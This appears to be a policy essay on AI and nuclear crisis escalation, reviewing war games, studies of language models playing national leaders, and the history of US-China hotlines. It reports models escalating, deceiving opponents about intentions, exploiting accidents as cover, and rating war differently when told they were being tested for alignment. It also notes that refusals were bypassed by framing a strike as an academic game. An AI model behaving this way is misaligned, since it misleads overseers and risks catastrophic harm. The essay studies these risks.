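Each government's fear can increase the other's. Suppose each starts by putting the chance that the other will strike at 20 per cent. Each then learns from its spies and satellites how nervous the other has become. A nervous rival is more likely to strike, so each revises its estimate to 20 per cent plus seven-tenths of the other's last estimate. The table compares a crisis without pauses with one in which officials have time before each revision to disprove a false report or telephone the other capital. Each pause lowers the estimate by ten percentage points.

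| Revision | Estimated chance of attack, no pauses | Estimated chance of attack, with pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| First | 34% | 24% |
| Second | 44% | 27% |
| Fourth | 55% | 30% |
| Sixth | 61% | 32% |
| Eventually | 67% | 33% |

Without pauses, the estimate passes 60 per cent at the sixth revision but never exceeds 67. A government whose threshold is 60 per cent therefore attacks at that revision, while one whose threshold is 80 keeps waiting. With pauses, neither attacks. Taking ten points off each revision lowers the final estimate by 33 points, because calming one side also calms the other.

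These numbers are invented, and the model barely addresses Schelling's question of whether two rational players could fall into this trap. If Washington knew that Beijing's estimate was 67 per cent and its threshold 80 per cent, it would know that Beijing was going to wait, and its own fear would have no basis. The spiral therefore occurs only if governments are unsure of each other's thresholds or suspect each other of believing a false alarm. Both conditions seem realistic. In 1950 Washington badly misjudged China's threshold for entering the Korean War.

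Machine-aided decisions could remove the pauses in a crisis. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a common worry about "flash wars", in which autonomous weapons turn a small clash into a large one before people can intervene. A nuclear crisis could speed up in a similar way even without autonomous weapons. If AI let staff officers produce an assessment in ten minutes instead of a day, six rounds of mutual alarm would fit into an hour instead of six days.

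Speed does harm only if alarming evidence arrives faster than reassuring evidence, which it probably would. A satellite can show almost immediately that a missile crew has left its base, but only the other government can explain why, and it may need hours to find out and agree to release the explanation. AI can speed up the detection of such movements much more easily than the government's explanation of them.

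### How a conventional war reaches nuclear forces

In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined how a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union could have turned nuclear without either side intending it. NATO's air forces expected to attack Soviet air defences, including radars that Moscow also needed for nuclear warning. The US Navy planned to hunt submarines in the northern seas, where the Soviet Union kept its missile submarines. NATO could have done both for ordinary military reasons, but Moscow might have become afraid as it saw its ability to retaliate shrink.

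Posen doubted that political leaders would notice the danger in time. Armed forces tend to prefer offensive plans, civilians seldom study the details, and the confusion of war makes it hard to see what the enemy is doing or why. In the model's terms, such a campaign raises Moscow's estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack. It also lowers the threshold for acting on that estimate, because waiting looks more dangerous.

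AI could make it harder for civilian leaders to oversee the choice of targets. A minister can ask an admiral why a submarine is on the target list. But if software has ranked several thousand targets by military value, it can identify the ones that matter to the enemy's nuclear forces only if someone has supplied that information, which the enemy has good reason to keep secret.

### Games with human players

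No two nuclear-armed great powers have fought a nuclear war, so researchers rely partly on war games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) reports a RAND war game in which people commanded forces that included many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also set their machines to different levels of autonomy to show resolve. This is worrying because a commander who gives machines more autonomy to look determined also gives up some ability to stop them.

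Wong and colleagues argue that deterrence used to depend on people understanding other people, and now also depends on people and machines interpreting one another's actions. For example, an officer may withdraw a ship to signal restraint, but the enemy's software may not recognize the withdrawal as a signal. The game supports the claim that machine speed can cause escalation, but it is little help in estimating how often. One exploratory exercise cannot separate the effect of the machines from that of the scenario or the particular players, and Wong and colleagues recommended gaming more scenarios.

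*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, the cyber war-game study by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, was larger, with 580 players, and closer to an experiment. The organisers varied whether a team could hack the enemy's nuclear command network and whether its own was vulnerable. They tested whether uncertainty about cyber weapons leads players to strike pre-emptively or to hold back, and whether certainty encourages attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

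*Hacking Nuclear Stability* found that fear about cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive to pre-empt. The danger came instead from attackers' confidence and from delegated launch authority. This is the best available evidence from human players, and it counts against the idea, close to Schelling's, that uncertainty leads to pre-emption. It also counts against any simple claim that a scare in a command network will make leaders strike first.

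The game could show whether fear makes people strike, but it could not test one part of Schelling's argument, that two frightened sides make each other more afraid. The teams played against a scenario with no live opponent, so there was no one to frighten when a team put its forces on alert.

Schneider has since argued, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), that far too much of the writing in this field rests on unfounded hypotheses about what cyber weapons can do and how nuclear decision-makers would respond. Specialists also disagree about whether entanglement can lead to inadvertent war or steadies a crisis by making the two sides depend on each other.

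### Language models as national leaders

Since 2024 researchers have also run games in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, play the leaders. Researchers can cheaply repeat these games thousands of times. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), models played eight nations over 14 simulated days. They chose from 27 actions, from negotiating trade agreements to using nuclear weapons, and a separate model described the consequences.

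All five models in the study escalated. They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most occasionally resorted to extreme violence or nuclear weapons, sometimes suddenly and without a predictable pattern. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, noted in a policy brief on the study that the most escalatory model was the only one not trained with human feedback, a standard method of making models follow instructions and avoid harm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites later work by Xu and colleagues that found similar results in 12 newer models.

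In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national-security experts and a set of language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed on strategy, but the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted with the wording of the scenario. The game offered no nuclear options, so its results are not direct evidence about nuclear use.

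*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a more recent study and the most discussed, set three leading models of the time against each other in 21 two-player games, with 329 turns in total. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. The action could differ from the announced intention.

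| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won, in games without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Won, in games with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for threats, and the paper gives it for both. The figure for nuclear use needs some care, because the category seems to include every option from a limited nuclear strike upwards, and two of those options are only threats to destroy cities.

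No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of actions. Threats worked poorly. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 escalated further when games had a deadline. In open-ended games it was so restrained that its opponents learned to ignore it, and it lost every game against the other models. When it was told that the side behind on a certain turn would lose, the highest level of escalation it typically reached rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to threatening cities. In one game it spent 18 turns building a reputation for doing less than it announced, then launched several nuclear strikes on the nineteenth. Tests using only open-ended games would have made it look like the safest of the three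 models.

### What the games reward

Payne's results depend heavily on the rules. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough territory won the game. A threat to destroy cities counted in full only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. The models saw descriptions of their options without numbers, so they could not calculate the best move, but they could see territory change hands each turn. Real leaders do not automatically gain territory by escalating further than their opponents.

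The written scenarios also pushed towards war. In one, both players read that the side that struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that failing to pre-empt meant certain destruction. In Schelling's terms, this sets F close to zero and S as high as it can go, so a government should attack on the slightest suspicion. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice in this scenario. This shows that the models can follow Schelling's logic when given the premises, but not whether they would adopt those premises in a real crisis.

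Payne included accidents to imitate the confusion of war. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on an internet forum, points out that the accidents could only escalate the conflict and happened 46 times in 21 games. They caused two of the three all-out wars, both times by replacing GPT-5.2's choice with a more extreme action. The post also counts by action instead of by game, and finds that even the most aggressive model used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in at most 11 per cent of its moves.

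The critic is right about the headline numbers, but the accidents are arguably the most relevant part of the experiment. Real accidents tend to look like escalation to outsiders, since no one would mistake a missile that fails to launch for an attack.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the rules. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to start a war under various conditions. The average was about 21, but it fell to about 7 when one added sentence said that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without that sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 with it. This shift came mainly from models giving less weight to winning, as most did not become much more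 sensitive to civilian deaths.

Language has a similar effect. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a country with nuclear weapons against one without them, and only the language of the prompt varied. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several refused to discuss a strike when asked directly, but all nine took part when it was presented as a move in an academic game. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing the prompt, or a setting that controls how random the output is, strongly affects how far models escalate. A developer could use this to make a military model more restrained, but an officer could undo that restraint by rephrasing the request.

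Panda and Reddie (2026) make a broader criticism in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. War games exist to study human judgement under pressure, they argue, so a game played only by language models provides information about the models but none about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They also offer a plausible reason why the models escalated. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence requires it, while officials voice their doubts in private, where models cannot learn from them.

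The models also had nothing to lose. Human players know the war is pretend too, but they have bodies, families and some mental picture of Hiroshima. Payne suggests that the taboo against nuclear use may rest partly on the feelings these evoke, and that models reasoning about nuclear war in the abstract may not fully inherit it.

### Playing a leader and advising one

A language model is much more likely to draft an assessment or a list of options for somebody else than to command nuclear forces, and no government proposes to give one that command. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on the drafting role in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a study by CSIS and the company Scale AI. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by specialists, 76 of them about escalation. They put each prompt to each model five times and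 collected about 380,000 answers.

As advisers, the models were far more restrained than Payne's players. They recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of escalation answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

Part of the contrast arises because one study counts games and the other counts single answers. If a model recommended nuclear use 2 per cent of the time, and its answers were independent, it would do so at least once in about a third of crises with 20 decisions, which is still well below 95 per cent. The rest of the difference probably comes from the scoring, the deadlines and an opponent that retaliates, though the two studies also used different models.

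Inconsistency may be a bigger problem than aggression in an AI adviser. All five runs gave the same recommendation for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked once would see one confidently worded answer and could not tell that a second try might have reversed it.

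The advice also varied by country. The models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States, although the scenarios were otherwise identical. Some of this difference may reflect real doctrine, since states differ in how early they threaten nuclear use. It could still mislead an American analyst who used a model to forecast a rival's actions, because the model might predict a nuclear threat from a government that was not considering one.

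A bad recommendation matters only if a person acts on it. Jensen and colleagues had no human comparison group, and they leave for later research whether a model's tendencies would change what people decide. The multiple-choice format also left out consulting allies, sending a private message and asking for more information, which a sensible adviser would probably suggest first.

### Games in which the two sides could talk

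The case for safeguards depends on evidence that crises go better when rivals can communicate or have agreed rules, but hardly any of this research tests that. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) comes closest. Two models repeatedly chose whether to attack or wait, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. A model scored highest by attacking while the other waited and lowest by waiting while the other attacked. Lasting peace scored higher for both than a mutual attack. In one version, the models could also send each other non-binding messages. Four models played 80 games of each version.

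| Outcome of 80 games | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 28 | 46 |
| One side attacked | 25 | 27 |
| Both attacked at once | 27 | 7 |

War broke out in 65 per cent of games without messages and 42.5 per cent of games with them. The drop came entirely from fewer simultaneous attacks, the kind of war that mutual fear should produce. One-sided attacks rose slightly. These results fit the view that a communication channel can prevent wars that neither side wants but will do little to stop a government that has decided to attack. The channel may also carry a risk, because some of the one-sided attacks may have hit players whom it had reassured.

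All but one of the wars in each version began in the first round, and each model could read the other's messages only from the second round onwards, so the messages themselves can hardly have prevented first-round attacks. The difference in the first round was that the prompt told the models they would be able to communicate. Perhaps this made a future of peaceful rounds look more achievable, or perhaps mentioning communication just made the prompt sound friendlier. Chupilkin's other study found that results were sensitive to wording, so the second explanation is hard to dismiss.

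In some games GPT-5 proposed its own safeguard, under which each side would announce any attack one round in advance so that neither had to fear a surprise. Governments similarly notify each other of missile tests. But GPT-5 attacked in most of its games, and nearly half of its public messages openly argued for attacking.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which four small models played 19,200 ten-round games in pairs. The prompt described some of the games as international relations. When the models could exchange non-binding messages, they switched choices between rounds 19 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent without messages, and both sides chose the co-operative option more often. But the messages may have corrected a quirk of small models, because two of the models switched back and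 forth almost every round without them, which no government does.

The accidents in Payne's war games show how a communication channel might fail, although he did not vary communication. A model that had escalated by accident could say so publicly but did not have to, and some models saw an advantage in keeping quiet. One wrote that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". A government in the same position might be tempted to let its rival go on thinking it was reckless.

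All these messages were promises that any player could break. None of the studies compared play with and without an agreed rule, such as a ban on entering nuclear command networks, or gave players a way to check what the other side told them. No one appears to have run an experiment in which human teams face the same AI incident and only half of them have a channel for explaining it. Such an experiment would cost very little compared with the systems it concerns. Until someone runs it, war games offer some support for the argument about AI hazards but, beyond Chupilkin's 160 games, almost none for the argument that safeguards would help.

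### Leaders who stepped back

A sceptic can accept all of this and remain unworried, because leaders who have faced nuclear war have been cautious, whatever technology they had. Kennedy and Khrushchev pulled back in 1962. China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999, without using nuclear weapons. Over the same decades, missiles became faster and more accurate, computers took over much of the work of warning of an attack, and there were false alarms. The sceptic sees AI as the latest in a long series of inventions that were expected to make nuclear war likely but did not lead to one.

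The model explains why caution might be so reliable. If the victim of a first strike can still destroy the attacker, F is nearly as large as S. With F at 98 and S at 100, a government would have to be 98 per cent sure of an attack for striking first to make sense, and hardly any warning system could make it that sure if the other side denied attacking. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise ties AI's effect on stability to second-strike capability.

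The sceptics make the stronger case about a leader who calmly considers a machine's advice to start a nuclear war, but the historical record they rely on is weaker evidence than it looks. Payne raises the possibility of survivorship bias, since people can study only the crises that ended without nuclear use. If there had been ten severe crises, each with a one-in-ten chance of ending in nuclear war, the world would still have had a 35 per cent chance of getting through all ten. Getting through them could therefore mean that leaders were very careful, or that they were moderately careful and lucky.

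Caution can also be a reason to attack first. In Chupilkin's games, GPT-5's output justified attacking in the first round because this "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". A leader convinced that missiles are about to arrive may see pre-emption the same way.

Above all, the caution of 1962 took time. Kennedy's advisers held 43 hours of recorded meetings, by Payne's count, and several of them at first favoured an air strike. On 23 October they agreed that if an American reconnaissance aircraft was shot down over Cuba, the United States would destroy the battery responsible. On 27 October a Soviet missile crew shot one down without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. Kennedy decided to wait, which he could do because the response still needed his order.

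## Why emergency channels fail

Kennedy could wait on 27 October 1962, but he had no quick way to ask Khrushchev who had ordered the missile crew to fire. Letters between the two leaders took hours to send, decode and translate, and one of Khrushchev's took nearly twelve. When Khrushchev finally agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba, he had his decision broadcast on Radio Moscow because that was faster.

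An emergency channel works only if the message reaches someone with the authority to hold back a military response, or someone who can quickly find that person. The recipient must be able to tell who sent the message and must believe what it says. All of this has to happen in time, which means within minutes if the receiving state is preparing to launch on warning.

Engineers can do a good deal to make an emergency channel fast and to confirm who is using it. Whether those people have the authority to act depends on how each government organises itself, and whether they believe each other depends largely on how the two governments have treated each other before.

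### Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and opened it that August. It used teleprinters, and Freeman and McFarland (2026) note in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that text was meant to "allow time to carefully read and then respond". Each government delivered encryption tapes through its embassy, so a forger would have needed the tapes as well as access to the line. Operators exchanged test messages around the clock, so both sides knew the line was working.

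American and Soviet leaders first used the Moscow–Washington hotline in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, off the Egyptian coast, and American carriers sent aircraft towards it. A Soviet commander who saw the aircraft heading for Egypt might have thought that the United States was joining the war, so Johnson told Kosygin where they were going and why. Soviet ships shadowing the American fleet could soon check this explanation, and Kosygin passed it on to Cairo.

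Johnson's message met all four needs. Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria. Johnson sent a calm reply and moved the fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

The hotline mattered less in the next Arab-Israeli war, in October 1973. It was working throughout, but neither side chose to use it at the most dangerous moment. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used it to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire, but he sent his most alarming message, a warning the next day that Moscow might act alone, through the Soviet embassy. American officials met late that night and raised the alert level of US forces worldwide, including nuclear forces, several hours before they answered him. They did not use the hotline to explain the alert, because they wanted Soviet intelligence to notice it and draw its own conclusions. The Soviet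 leaders were puzzled and decided not to respond in kind.

Freeman and McFarland write that Washington and Moscow used the hotline dozens of times during the Cold War. They quote Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, who called it "invaluable in major crises" in 1983. He was then proposing improvements to the line, so he had a reason to praise it, but the exchange over the Liberty supports his claim.

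In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which opened the following year. The centres handle routine messages between officials, including the notifications that New START required. In November 2024 Russia used this link to give Washington about 30 minutes' notice before firing a new intermediate-range missile, which can carry nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The warning arrived even though relations were dreadful and Russia had suspended New START. Officials in the two centres had been exchanging messages about missiles for more than 30 years, and this habit probably helped.

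The centres have had less success with cyber operations. In 2013 the two governments agreed to use them also for warnings about cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration sent Moscow a warning about interference in the American presidential election. The message reached the right office promptly, but Moscow denied the operation. A government could likewise deny responsibility for an AI agent caught in a military network.

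A government can also receive a warning and fail to pass it on to the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off Norway that looked like a submarine-launched missile, and officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Moscow weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crew.

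### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have several channels. In 1998 they agreed on a secure telephone line between their presidents and signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which naval and air officers meet to discuss safety. They added a defence telephone link in 2008, extended it to video in 2015, and set up a hotline on cybercrime in 2016. Most of the record below comes from Freeman and McFarland.

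| Incident | How Washington tried to communicate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, May 1999 | A call from President Clinton | President Jiang Zemin refused it for several days |
| American and Chinese military aircraft collide near Hainan, April 2001 | A call from the US ambassador to the foreign ministry | The ministry waited 12 hours to answer |
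| A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone, December 2016 | Radio messages between ships | The Chinese crew acknowledged them, then ignored them |
| Beijing fears an American attack before the US election, autumn 2020 | The defence telephone link | General Mark Milley reached his counterpart and reassured him |
| Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan, August 2022 | Calls from the defence secretary and from Milley | Neither man reached his counterpart |
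| The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon, February 2023 | The defence telephone link | China's defence minister refused the call |

The 2001 collision is the case most like an AI incident, because neither government had ordered it and each needed to know what had happened. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged American aircraft landed on Hainan with 24 people aboard, and China held them for 11 days while diplomats negotiated the wording of a letter of regret. The Chinese government presumably first heard about the collision from the armed forces that had lost the pilot. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal by Karson and Koh from the think tank IAPS, reports that calls on the presidential line also went unanswered in 1999 and 2001.

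After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled talks between regional commanders, defence policy talks and the maritime safety meetings. It never formally suspended the defence telephone link, but Karson and Koh argue that cancelling the other contacts made the link unusable. Contacts remained limited even after the Woodside summit, according to the Portuguese news report *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* (Diário de Notícias).

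The defence link failed during the balloon episode, the kind of incident American officials thought it was for. When Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, tried to call after the shoot-down, China's defence ministry replied that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". The link's design is also a problem, since Karson and Koh report that a call requires 48 hours' notice. That delay may be tolerable for a drifting balloon, but a government that had found an unknown agent in its warning network could not wait two days.

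The one success in the table came when Beijing feared an imminent attack. Freeman and McFarland suggest that China and the United States may disagree about what counts as a crisis. Beijing wanted to hear what the Americans intended in 2020 but saw no such need in 2023. This is mildly encouraging, because the other five incidents brought neither country close to nuclear war and may make the channels look worse than they would be in a real emergency. But it is only one case, and it had outside help from retired officials and academics in unofficial talks, who had already passed China's fears on to the Pentagon.

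If Beijing does answer mainly when it feels threatened, the channel would work better when China is the one threatened than when the United States is. Chinese leaders who found an American agent in their command network would want an explanation and might well take the call. If a Chinese agent turned up in an American network, Washington would feel threatened, and Beijing would have less reason to answer.

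### Military contacts in 2026

China and the US had more military contact in 2026 than they had had for several years. Officers met under the maritime agreement in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, when they also chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The commander of China's Eastern Theatre, which faces Taiwan, is the kind of officer an emergency message would need to reach. He led a delegation to a conference of defence chiefs in Canada that the US Pacific Command co-hosted, where it met American representatives.

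A US-Chinese working group on crisis communication and prevention met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Global Times calls this the group's fourth meeting, which looks right because a US announcement carried by Defense-Aerospace records the first meeting of a Crisis Communications Working Group in October 2020. Diário de Notícias instead describes it as the first meeting of a group set up after the September summit. Four meetings in six years is infrequent, though the latest came only five weeks after the two governments promised to speed up the work.

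The Pentagon said afterwards that the delegations had discussed "additional channels" and ways to communicate quickly, but gave no details. A Pentagon official responsible for China, Taiwan and Mongolia led the US delegation, and a Chinese colonel led the other. Officials at this level can draft procedures but could not hold back a military response. The two militaries have not announced signing the memorandum they promised in September. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) found China's one-page account of the summit light on details.

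Nuclear diplomacy is more limited. The last US-China meeting on nuclear arms control was in November 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In 2026 officials met quietly on the sidelines of international gatherings to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. One advantage of quiet contact is that a government gains little by cancelling an unannounced meeting to show displeasure.

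### Beijing's reasons for silence

The simplest of Freeman and McFarland's explanations for China's behaviour is organisational. Information in the Chinese system flows down more easily than up, and officials below the top have little authority to decide anything. An officer who spoke to Americans without instructions could be accused of being under foreign influence. Nobody therefore wants to talk until the leadership has consulted the relevant parts of the party and state and settled on a response, which may take days. A message might reach someone with authority by then, but far too late.

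Silence can also be deliberate. Chinese strategists have written about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage, and China's armed forces aim to shape a crisis to the country's advantage, sometimes by escalating. Refusing a call is an easy way to express anger, and it leaves the other side guessing. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* warns both governments about a related conflict between two messages each wants to send, that it desires peace and that it is willing to escalate. A leader may worry that taking a reassuring call makes him seem less willing to escalate.

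Beijing's main objection concerns American operations near its coast. On this account, Chinese leaders see hotlines as seat belts for speeding drivers, because an American commander who knows someone will answer the telephone may fly closer to China. They also think a code of conduct for encounters at sea and in the air would legitimise operations they want to stop. Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026) reported that China's armed forces praised the Hawaii talks in May 2026 for helping to avoid miscalculation, but condemned "close-in reconnaissance and harassment targeting China" in the same statement.

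The reasoning is coherent, but the evidence for it is weak. American reconnaissance flights near China began long before the defence link existed, and they continued while Beijing was refusing calls in 2022 and 2023. Closing the channels may also have made encounters more dangerous.

The objection is stronger for AI. If a channel exists for reporting accidents, a state might be more willing to deliberately send agents into a rival's networks, because it could claim they had gone astray if they were caught.

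Two Chinese scholars cited by Freeman and McFarland attribute China's reluctance to the balance of power. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China cannot risk the openness Washington and Moscow had with each other, because it is not Washington's military equal as Moscow was. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that China puts building up and concealing its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance. If they are right, Beijing may become more willing to talk as its arsenal grows. Its leaders also think crisis hotlines distract from what they consider the root cause of instability, Washington's refusal to accept China's political system and core interests.

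### How Washington reads the silence

American officials learned during the Cold War to assume that a hotline message is urgent and that a responsible government answers it. When Beijing does not answer, they may conclude that it is using the danger as leverage, and Freeman and McFarland's evidence suggests that they are sometimes right. But the silence could also mean that a committee in Beijing is still meeting. The caller cannot tell which explanation is correct, and a wrong guess would be dangerous in a nuclear crisis.

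Washington has been less consistent about communicating than its complaints imply. It used a nuclear alert as a signal in 1973 without explaining it, and it broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Washington and Beijing both withhold communication to make a point, although Beijing has done so more often during incidents.

Freeman and McFarland advise Washington to lower its expectations. Beijing often agrees to new channels after a crisis to repair relations. The talks on the presidential line, for example, followed the 1996 confrontation over Taiwan. Beijing's willingness to negotiate the incident channel in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that it will use the channel.

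One recommendation is to establish contacts that neither side would bother to suspend. A model is the regular talks between the United States and China that began under President Eisenhower, who by some counts threatened China with nuclear attack eight times. The talks continued until Kissinger's visit in 1971, although the two governments did not recognise each other and the meetings were reportedly little more than structured shouting matches.

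### Why an honest message may not persuade

Suppose that Beijing answers at once, and that an American official truthfully explains that an AI agent has gone astray. The Chinese official must still decide whether to believe it, because an attacker would also claim an accident. Bayes' rule has a convenient form for this problem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for an attack is the chance that the other government would send this message if it were attacking, divided by the chance that it would send the same message after an accident.

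Suppose the odds of an attack stand at 10 to 1, or about 91 per cent, which is roughly what one alarm from a good sensor might justify in a crisis. To bring them down to 1 to 2, or 33 per cent, the message must be 20 times likelier after an accident than before an attack:

10 × 1/20 = 1/2

This standard is hard to meet. Even if a government sent the message after every accident, the ratio could reach 20 only if an attacker would send the same message at most 5 per cent of the time. An attacker loses nothing by sending a bare denial, and many would try it.

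In the hypothetical cases below, the odds of an attack start at 10 to 1.

| Kind of message | Chance of sending it after an accident | Chance of sending it during an attack | Odds of attack if it arrives | Odds of attack if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare claim, from a government that seldom explains itself | 50% | 50% | 10 to 1 (91%) | 10 to 1 (91%) |
| A bare claim, from a government that usually reports accidents | 90% | 45% | 5 to 1 (83%) | 55 to 1 (98%) |
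| A claim with evidence that the recipient can check | 80% | 4% | 1 to 2 (33%) | 48 to 1 (98%) |

A government that will strike first only if it thinks an attack is more than 80 per cent likely would still strike after the bare claim in the second row, but would hold back after the claim with evidence. A one-in-three chance of nuclear attack is appalling, but it gives a leader good reason to wait for more information.

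A habit of reporting also creates a risk, because when a government nearly always explains its accidents, a missing explanation is alarming in itself. A broken line or a slow duty officer could then raise the odds from 10 to 1 to about 50 to 1. Beijing's record is erratic, so its silence at least carries little information. Two governments that begin to rely on a channel therefore have to make sure it survives a crisis. Christian Ruhl, an expert on global risks whose work Freeman and McFarland cite, argues that a text-only line is easier to protect from damage in a conflict.

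Several weaker pieces of evidence can together reach the required ratio. If the message alone halves the odds that the event was deliberate, and an independent observation is ten times as likely after an accident as after a deliberate act, the combined ratio is 20. In 1967 Johnson explained what his aircraft were doing, and Soviet ships could check by watching them.

The owner of a stray AI agent could also offer evidence by listing the network addresses from which the agent operates, revealing how it got in, and handing over the means of shutting it down. An attacker would seldom give these away, because doing so would end the attack. A report sent before the victim discovers the intrusion could be just as persuasive, because an attacker has no reason to warn a victim who has not noticed anything. The same report would be far less persuasive afterwards. A government can give such an early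 warning only if it quickly finds out what its own agents are doing, and OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion.

Secrecy is the other obstacle. A log from an agent that strayed outside a company's test might be embarrassing, but one from a military operation would reveal the operation's targets and methods, and perhaps other networks the agent had entered. Governments are therefore least likely to offer proof about the incidents that frighten a rival most. The two governments could agree beforehand on a few items to disclose that would persuade the other side without exposing a whole operation, but neither has said it is considering this.

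### The channel for AI incidents

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 might avoid some of these problems. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two governments do not need to trust each other first if they accept that they share vulnerabilities. He wants named points of contact, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agreed that the two sides could easily set up such a system, but questioned whether they would use it effectively.

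Bessent said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. But by mid-November neither had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

**Staff.** The people on duty need to understand AI and be able to reach their leaders quickly. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution with both the expertise and the access. Bessent has Trump's confidence, but his department has little background in AI and his staff is small. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government, has the most expertise in evaluating them but cannot regulate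 them. Its standing is also insecure, because in April 2026 the White House removed its new director after four days. The National Security Agency has both expertise and influence, but Beijing might not welcome explanations from an American spy agency. In China, responsibility is spread across the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the armed forces.

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department and CAISI run the American end of the emergency channel, and that China's foreign ministry and internet regulator run the Chinese end. They point to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in Washington, which is led by a State Department official with a serving military officer as deputy. Their version would have a deputy from CAISI instead. That would help with technical questions, but it would remove the person best placed to call a military command post.

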